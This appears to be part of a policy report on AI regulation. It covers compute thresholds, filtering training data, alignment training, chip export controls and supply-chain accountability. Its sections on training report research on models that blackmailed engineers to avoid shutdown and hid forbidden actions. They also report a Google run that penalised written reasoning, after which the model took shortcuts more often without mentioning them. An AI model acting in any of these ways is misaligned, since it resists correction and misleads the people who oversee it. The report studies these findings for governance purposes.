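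Neither the EU nor California has outside standards of this kind for training data. A company can fail the data check before its model produces any output, so under the breach test this is a non-output rule. Its aim is still largely to control content. Companies must screen out material including calls to overthrow the state, pornography and ethnic hatred, and the standard also includes tests of the model's answers on these subjects. The percentages also depend on who decides what is harmful, which in China is ultimately the government.

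### Counting the arithmetic

The EU and California both use the amount of computation in training to identify the models that need the most attention. They measure it in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, while California's threshold is 10^26.

For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

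Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The computer does about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, to process the token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

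Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP (6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion). That is well above the EU's threshold and about a third of California's. With the same training text, a model would cross the EU's threshold at about 111 billion parameters and California's at about 1.1 trillion.

For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. For an image model, it is easier to estimate training compute by multiplying chip time by chip speed. Stable Diffusion's 150,000 hours on A100 chips, at 30% of their top speed, come to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

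| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Small model trained on a larger one's answers | 30 billion | 5 trillion | 9 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Stable Diffusion, first version | (from chip time) | (from chip time) | about 5 × 10^22 | No | No |

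Training compute is a rough guide to how capable a general model is, and so to a few extreme dangers, but it helps very little in predicting whether someone can use a model for harassment. Training Stable Diffusion took about one two-hundredth of the EU's compute threshold, yet an app built on it generated nude images of a reporter who had uploaded ordinary selfies.

The main attraction of a training compute threshold is that a company can calculate its compute use before training starts and know which duties will apply. The threshold also spares the thousands of small developers who will never come near it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using it as a first filter to select models for closer examination, not to decide what precautions a model needs.

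The EU's threshold is closer to this advice. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. In California the threshold is part of the definition, so the law doesn't cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable it is.

### How models slip under the line

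Distillation is the most direct way. A developer has a large model write millions of answers and trains a small model on them. The small model gains much of the large model's skill for far less computing. The small model in the table used less than a tenth of the EU's threshold. Even if the 400-billion-parameter model had written all 5 trillion tokens of the small model's training text, that would add 4 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token, and the total would still be below the threshold. SB 53 counts the original training run and later changes to a model, but doesn't mention the computing used to train a separate teacher model.

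Later-stage training causes a different problem because it can add a lot of ability for relatively little computing. At this stage, after a model has learned from a large body of text, developers have it attempt problems and reward good answers. Both laws count this computing, SB 53 explicitly, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release. But the simple formula undercounts it, because the model has to generate many attempts before it learns from any of them. Neither threshold counts the computing a finished model uses to answer a question, though using more often produces better answers.

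Falling costs weaken the threshold even if nobody tries to avoid it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That is mainly the cost of running a model, so it can't simply be converted into training FLOP. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. If training compute fell 13-fold a year instead, it would take about 11 months.

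Meanwhile, companies keep building bigger models, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer unusual. Raising the threshold would exempt those but miss more of the efficient new models, and lowering it would do the opposite. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation. In California, a state department will recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds, but its summary lists no power to lower them.

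### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies based on how much they spend on AI research and development. They argue that much of the danger comes from how an organisation behaves, such as how it guards its weights, what it lets its models do internally, and whether managers listen to their safety staff, and that a rule about one finished model addresses this behaviour poorly. A company-wide rule would also cover small distilled models, and a laboratory can't easily hide a billion dollars of spending.

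A model-based rule can miss some models even at a company it covers. Under SB 53, a large developer has to apply its framework only to its frontier models. If it distils one of them into a small model below 10^26 FLOP, the statute doesn't require it to apply the framework to the small model or publish a report on it.

Revenue and AI spending are both imperfect measures for deciding which companies to regulate. Revenue is easy to check, but a laboratory with billions from investors and no product to sell has no revenue, so it stays out of California's upper tier. Spending on AI is a better sign of ambition, but accountants can dispute what counts, and a bank might spend heavily on harmless software. Companies could also split up to stay below a threshold, so SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue. Even a good measure of companies doesn't determine which of a developer's hundreds of models need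 expensive safety tests, so a regulator would still need a way to sort the models.

American legislators have combined tests of the model with tests of the company. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York's original act set a $100 million threshold for a model's computing costs. The state later adopted California's revenue test. The FRONTIER Act's "large" tier would cover only developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. In each case, the company test applies only to developers that already have a model above 10^26 FLOP, so it can only narrow the law's reach.

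A small laboratory that publishes a cheap but capable open-weight model therefore meets neither test. Of the Western laws, only the EU's could cover it, because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

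## Do changes made in training last better than output filters?

Development rules assume that a company can make a model safer before release and that the change will last. Unlike an output filter, a change made in training is part of the weights, so it is copied with them. How well it lasts depends on what the developer is trying to change. In experiments, keeping rare technical knowledge out of a model has held up fairly well, while training a model to behave well has had mixed results.

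### Leaving out the dangerous text

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Developers usually add safeguards afterwards by training the model to refuse or to "unlearn" a subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that fine-tuning can undo such safeguards within several hundred steps. They tested whether a model never trained on the dangerous text would withstand more fine-tuning.

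The team used facts about subjects such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects, and software then searched the training data for the terms. The strict filter removed every document containing two or more of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last part of training and restored roughly half of them. It used less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

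The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula for training FLOP, roughly 1/440 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

It was hard to measure how little the filtered models knew, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard four-choice test, where random guessing would score 25%. The team removed questions whose answers other models could guess without reading the question, and added a version in which the model never sees the choices together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop.

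The team then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this, over ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly broke those later safeguards, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing biology knowledge. A firm that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove a later safeguard by accident.

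The attack was cheap in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, or perhaps $100 at common rental prices. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more. They think the real obstacle is getting good data. Producing the stand-in documents and related test questions cost more than $200,000, and real weapons material would probably be harder to assemble. An expert in the field could do it but would have less need of the model.

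### Do the results hold elsewhere?

Anthropic tested data filtering on its own models and found a smaller effect than the headline number suggests. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to a random baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities. A third-party summary of the paper gives the scores as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. If guessing scores 25%, the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8, but the drop was only about three percentage points. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, so the test could not have shown a large drop.

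The 2026 follow-ups used smaller models than O'Brien's. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes work by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. In that work, filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more as the models got bigger. That is encouraging, but the most capable models are far larger, and the trend may not continue at that size.

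Filtering may also work better when combined with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and mixed in training steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. At one billion parameters, bringing the model up to the level of an unfiltered one took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that attackers will run short of data before computing power, a 20-fold increase could be a serious obstacle.

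Leaving data out of training is a much weaker obstacle when that data is public. Evo 2's developers excluded viral genomes from the genetic sequences used to train the biology model, but anyone can download many viral genomes from public databases. Other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

Filtering training data also has drawbacks for the developer. Like output filters, it catches some harmless text and lets some harmful text through, and it can miss text planted on purpose. It is slow to correct, because adding a subject back to the pretraining data or removing another means training the model again. By comparison, Anthropic trained a new output classifier within weeks of learning about a jailbreak. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one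 fixed set of abilities, so a vaccine laboratory gets a model with the same gaps as everyone else's. The company has also worked on confining dual-use knowledge to a removable part of the weights, which would let it give vetted users the complete model and everyone else the reduced one.

### Handing the model the missing page

A model whose training data was filtered to remove facts about viruses can still understand text about them. If a user pastes a scientific paper into the prompt, the model can answer questions about it much as it would about any other document. An agent with a search tool can find the paper by itself.

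O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models trained on filtered data could use harmful information supplied in a prompt. They asked 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a harmful subject, blocked these answers. But it is one of the safeguards added later in training, which fine-tuning removes, and no combination of defences stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

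The researchers point out that a person who can search for a paper can also read it, so the model may add little. That reply is fair when the danger lies in a single fact stated plainly in one paper, but weaker when the work consists of finding 50 papers, reconciling them and explaining the result to a beginner, a job people increasingly give to agents. A company that runs a closed model has more options because it can control what the model reads. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model a database of sensitive knowledge and opening it only to trusted users.

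### Training a model to behave well

Some harms don't depend on rare knowledge. Two teams that filtered toxic text out of training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or going along with a harmful request. A developer also can't filter out everything an agent might misuse. A coding agent has to know how to delete files, so the developer has to train it not to delete the wrong ones.

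Nobody can train a model on every situation it will meet. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several companies fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this in older Claude models. Training on cases like the test improved the test score, but the improvement didn't carry over to separate audits.

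Training on examples of good responses worked better when the examples included ethical reasoning. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that, on a test that tempted the model to use blackmail, examples of good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and the same examples with ethical reasoning added cut it to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. Its misbehaviour fell to about zero on one set of fictional dilemmas, even though the AI faced these dilemmas itself instead of advising someone else. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test.

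Other attempts to get this kind of transfer have had mixed results. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave, between pretraining and the usual training for good conduct. Two models with identical later training adopted different values depending on which documents they had read. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a more discouraging experiment. Documents about badly behaved AI made a model worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AI. Together, the results suggest that the benefit is fragile, though they don't directly contradict each other, because the two teams used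 different documents, models and later training.

Known faults are easier to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public tests, so the agents could measure their progress.

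Lindsey (2026) gives a less optimistic assessment from Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, which came from older models in fictional scenarios. Some training does transfer to new contexts, but developers can't yet rely on it.

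### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also make bad conduct harder to detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch "reward hacking", where a model earns credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. A coding model might alter the test meant to check its code.

In one training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from the company's safety report. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs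 of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start of the run, 112 of them silently. If the 26% rise applies to the total, it took 1,260 by the end, about 459 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, even though anyone counting suspicious words would have reported a great improvement.

This was a small run that didn't feed into any released model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning. There, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee honesty. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers experimenting on open models added a common penalty that discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour. The model learned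 to cheat while its written reasoning described an honest attempt. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing the reasoning down, which gives developers less to read.

### Which duties the experiments support

For dangerous knowledge, the evidence best supports a duty to fine-tune an open-weight model before release and check whether the knowledge returns. Article 55 of the AI Act already requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk, but testing with prompts alone isn't enough. In O'Brien and colleagues' prompt tests, filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally, and only fine-tuning revealed the difference between them. Developers also have to decide on filtering before pretraining begins, so by the time a duty applies at release, changing that decision is expensive.

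Regulators would need to know what a company filtered. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI wrote that it had removed hazardous biological material from the training data of an open-weight model. But O'Brien and colleagues found that no major developer had published precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. The EU's documentation duty could lead companies to disclose this, but it exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk.

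China's numerical check on training data would do little against this danger. If one document in 10,000 contained weapons knowledge, a random sample of 4,000 would include none of those documents about two times in three. Even if the sample did include one, the data could still pass, because up to 4% of the sample may fail.

The evidence on conduct is too unsettled for a law to prescribe a training method. It better supports a duty to test models in situations unlike those in their training and to keep monitoring them in use. Regulators should be wary of judging a model by how rarely its reasoning mentions cheating, because a company could improve that score by deliberately penalising the written reasoning during training, as Google did by accident. Disclosing whether training included such penalties would take companies little effort and would help outside assessors judge how far to trust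 the reasoning.

For abusive imagery, there is less reason to rely on training. The EU's July amendment lists cleaning the training data among the possible safeguards against undressing tools, and removing nude pictures probably does make a model worse at producing them. But the experiments on filtering used text and genetic sequences, and their most hopeful finding depends on the removed material being scarce, which pornography is not. Hawkins and colleagues also found that a home user can quickly add a real person's likeness to an image model. It is therefore reasonable to require cleaned data from a company that also runs output filters. Once an image model's weights are public, rules for the people who build and distribute undressing tools are likely to achieve more.

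## How do rules on chips and cloud computing work?

Developers need chips to train a model and more chips to run it. Chips are easier to control than most of what goes into AI, partly because they are physical. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once dismissed talk of smuggling by saying that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. An inspector can count such machines, and a chip that goes to one buyer is not available to another. By contrast, the weights of DeepSeek-V3 would fit on a portable hard drive, and anyone with a copy can make more.

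Chips also come from few companies. Cen and colleagues tried to measure how few by searching the web, month by month, for news about 36 large model providers. They then used a language model to extract the relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 documents dated November 2022 to October 2026, which produced a network of about 9,700 organisations.

For each part of the network, the researchers calculated every company's share of the recorded relationships, squared the shares and added them up. The result is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. One divided by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. The 740 companies in chips and computing were as concentrated as about 18 equal-sized companies. The equivalent figure was about 28 for the 1,204 companies in models and 38 for the 559 in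 data.

Nvidia was the main connector in computing, with links to 165 organisations outside its own cluster of business partners. AMD, a rival chip designer, had 48 such links, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for both, had 27. These numbers count relationships, not sales, so they understate how much the industry depends on TSMC. A manufacturer with a few huge customers has few links, but if TSMC stopped production, most of the industry would run short of chips.

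The choice of starting companies also affects the results. Nvidia was one of the 36 and TSMC was not, so the searches were bound to find more about Nvidia. TSMC was still the furthest upstream of the well-connected suppliers, which makes that finding easier to trust. Cen and colleagues also relied on public documents, mostly in English, so private deals and much of the Chinese market are missing.

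### Four years of chip controls

The United States has used this concentration more than any other government. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and it revised them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply these chips to a company that is based in China or has a Chinese parent, even if the chips go to a third country.

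Policy has changed direction several times since then. In January 2025, under the outgoing Biden administration, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required licences worldwide and, for the first time, controlled the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce this "AI Diffusion Rule". Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS issued guidance in May 2026 that the older rule on Chinese-owned companies still applied, which suggests that some exporters had thought the 2025 announcement covered that rule too.

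BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls on China by moving some chips from a presumption that officials would refuse a licence to case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, an exporter can ship at most half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. An American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

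In November 2026 BIS tightened the controls again with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, restricts chip rentals and adds a licence requirement for five countries where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the rule came out in the week of President Trump's planned visit to China, while the administration was divided over chip sales.

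| Measure | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports to China | Exporter | Chip's performance, plus the buyer's location or headquarters | In force; case-by-case review for some chips since January |
| Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Exporter | Destination, unless the buyer is a US-based company and the exporter files reports | In force since 19 November |
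| Checks by chip factories | Manufacturers and packagers | An order for an advanced chip from a designer without approved status | In force since 2025; stricter since November |
| Remote access | Exporter or data-centre operator | Large amounts of computing for a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | In force since 19 November; existing services have until 17 February 2027 |
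| Chip location checks | Exporter, under rules the Commerce Department would write | Export of a covered chip | Bill in Congress |

The factory checks are meant to stop a Chinese company from getting around the controls by designing its own AI chip and having a foreign factory make it, perhaps through a front company. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires manufacturers to vet new customers and report on the riskier ones. Manufacturers must presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise, and the November rule leaves designers in restricted countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

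### Finding out where a chip is

An export licence controls only a chip's first shipment. To detect what happens afterwards, the Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", such as on-site inspections, statements from the company, or signals from the chip itself. The Commerce Department would choose among these and have up to a year to impose the requirement.

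The signal method can be hard to fake. A server at a known place sends the chip a random question, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 750 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler could try to extract the signing key and use it to answer from Singapore, or could disconnect the chip, though the missing replies would be a reason to inspect.

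The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Some of the bill's supporters also have a commercial interest in it. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), relaying NBC, names three companies that back the bill and develop location technology.

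In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) points out a simpler weakness in the version that a House committee passed in March. The bill provides for "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence. In mid-November negotiators were still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence act.

### Renting instead of buying

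Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy restricted chips could legally rent them in another country. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The November rule narrows this gap by attaching a condition to the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to give a company based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country a "significant" amount of computing. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, the operator needs the licence. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly likely, so a company can't protect itself by not asking. Exporters and data centres have to check who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

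Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or about 570 of the fastest chips eligible for the easier China review.

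That is a small cluster by the standards of the leading laboratories. But if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed, a cluster exactly at the threshold would do about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day. It could match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months, though it would need more than a year to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP. The rule doesn't affect smaller jobs. For example, O'Brien and colleagues needed only two chips for 17 hours to fine-tune their filtered models on the missing biology.

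The November rule's customer checks focus on a particular group of countries. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would have made American cloud companies verify all their foreign customers and report when one trained a large model with potential for cyberattacks. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would put controls on renting chips into statute.

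### A customer in Singapore

Suppose a robotics company registered in Singapore asks an American cloud provider for 1,000 H100s in Malaysia for 120 days. That comes to 15.8 million TPP, so the provider has to find out where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. It can ask for registration papers, a list of shareholders and a bank account. The provider needs a licence if the parent is in Shenzhen, but not if the company really is Singaporean.

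Once the work starts, the provider can see how many chips are running, how much power they draw, how much data moves between them and where people log in from. Training usually keeps all the chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while a chatbot's load rises and falls through the day with demand. The provider can also estimate the total computation. If the chips run at 40% of their top speed, this customer would use about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or two-fifths of the EU's threshold.

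A cloud provider could report who signed the contract, who owns the customer, how much computing the customer used and whether the pattern of use looked like training. It could not tell from this what the model was for, because a model that steers warehouse robots can put the same load on the chips as one that steers military drones. To find out more, the provider would have to read the customer's code and data, which customers often encrypt and many providers promise not to inspect.

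The ownership check also has gaps. The rule covers "indirect" access, so it applies if the Singaporean company passes the computing on to a Chinese laboratory. But a resale contract won't appear on the shareholder list, and the provider may have to rely on clues such as logins from China or a new company with no staff and a large budget. The customer could also rent 500 chips from each of two unconnected providers. Each order would be below the threshold, though training one model across two clouds is slow and awkward.

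The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks videos or products for users. This exemption depends on what the customer uses the chips for, which is hard for the provider to judge. A Chinese video company might rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and use half of them to train a language model. The provider might notice the change in load but might not be able to tell what caused it, because recommendation models also need training.

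### Smuggling and its effects

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so estimates depend on shipment records, power use and informants. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. They work for SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and used its data. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. The estimate is a minimum and comes from a single firm, so it is better evidence of large-scale smuggling than of any specific total.

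Prosecutions have covered only a small part of a trade that size. Sputnik reports that in March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China. At about $40,000 per chip, servers included, the alleged shipments would amount to about 60,000 chips, less than a tenth of the SemiAnalysis figure. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are seeking records of an investigation into chip diversion in Singapore because they suspect that officials mishandled it.

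The controls' effect on Chinese developers is harder to judge. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest closed models by some months. Supporters can say that the gap would be smaller without the controls, critics can say that four years of restrictions gained only months, and both may be right. Chinese laboratories have also had smuggled chips, rented chips and, since January, some licensed ones, so their progress is a poor test of what tight controls would do. They clearly still want American chips. Cen and colleagues' dataset includes a report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the United States allowed the sales.

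The November rule has had a quicker effect on business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud deals delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The firm expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run them abroad. Two weeks of cancelled contracts show that cloud companies take the rule seriously, but they don't yet show that anyone has trained a weaker model because of it.

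### Safety or advantage?

Some of the reasons BIS gives for the November rule are about safety, such as keeping advanced AI from people who would use it to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. But its press release also lists "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership" as part of the agency's mission, and the design of the controls fits that aim better.

The rule on remote access depends on where a company has its headquarters, regardless of how dangerous its project is or how carefully it works. A Chinese hospital group needs a licence to rent 1,000 chips for reading X-rays, while an American laboratory with no safety plan can rent 100,000 without one. The January conditions also require exporters to show that sales to China won't delay orders from American customers, a requirement that protects domestic supply rather than safety.

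The two aims can still overlap. If fewer organisations can train the most capable models, governments have fewer developers to watch, and a hostile state may take longer to get a dangerous ability. But the controls don't make the remaining developers more careful. A rule aimed purely at safety would apply to any very large training run, whoever paid for it, and would require the developer to disclose what precautions it had taken. California's SB 53 is closer to such a rule than the chip controls are, though it puts the duty on the developer and not on the company that rents out the chips.

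### What the controls cost

SIA (2025) complained that the AI Diffusion Rule covered "a vast array of mainstream computing products", including consumer ones, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. The November rule partly addresses this complaint by setting a threshold and exempting recommender systems. Above the threshold, most harmless projects still face the same rules as harmful ones. Officials can make exceptions by granting licences, but an applicant with a harmless project still has to wait and may have to explain its plans to a foreign government.

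Privacy is a less serious problem for the rules as they stand. A chip can prove roughly where it is without revealing what it is computing, and an ownership check doesn't require anyone to read a customer's files. Privacy will come under more pressure later if the checks keep missing disguised customers, or if legislators want to know what large training runs are for. The obvious next step would be to make cloud companies inspect what their customers are running. Those inspections would occasionally uncover a weapons project, but they would also expose trade secrets and medical records.

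Another drawback is that the controls may strengthen the industry they are meant to hold back. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that they give companies such as Huawei and Cambricon a market that Nvidia would otherwise hold. That is plausible, since a Chinese laboratory that can't count on American chips has good reason to adapt its software to local ones. But the American controls also cover manufacturing equipment and foreign factories, so Huawei may have more orders than it can fill. Repeated changes of policy are probably the worst approach, because they discourage Chinese buyers from depending on Nvidia while still letting them stock up on its chips.

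As training becomes more efficient, developers can do more with the same number of chips. Laboratories with more chips benefit from the same improvements, so chip controls can preserve their lead even while everyone advances. The controls are much less useful for keeping a particular ability, such as help with a biological weapon, out of reach, because that ability requires fewer chips each year.

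## Who is responsible when one company builds on another's model?

Suppose an employer screens job applications with software that ranks women too low. The employer bought the software from a recruitment firm, which built it on a vendor's AI agent. The vendor rents the agent's language model from the model's developer. The fault could lie in the model's training data, the vendor's instructions to the agent, the CVs the recruitment firm used for fine-tuning, or the way these parts work together.

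*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see along its own supply chain. A company usually knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps those one step further on. Even then, a model's developer rarely knows what its customers' customers will use the model for, and those firms can't examine how the developer trained it. A risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, so often nobody in the chain can do one properly.

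Hidden instructions are a simple example. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each firm in a chain can add its own system prompt, a standing instruction that shapes every answer, but can see only the one it wrote. If the agent vendor had told the model to prefer candidates without career breaks, women who had taken maternity leave would rank lower, and the recruitment firm might never learn why.

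Customers often can't bargain for more information. Cobbe and colleagues note that large AI companies offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts in which they disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services but keep the right to change or withdraw those services.

### What suppliers owe to builders

Article 25 of the AI Act divides duties along the supply chain for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. In this example, the recruitment firm is the provider. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, others become providers if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that used an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants would probably become a provider this way and be responsible for the testing and documentation of a system it didn't build.

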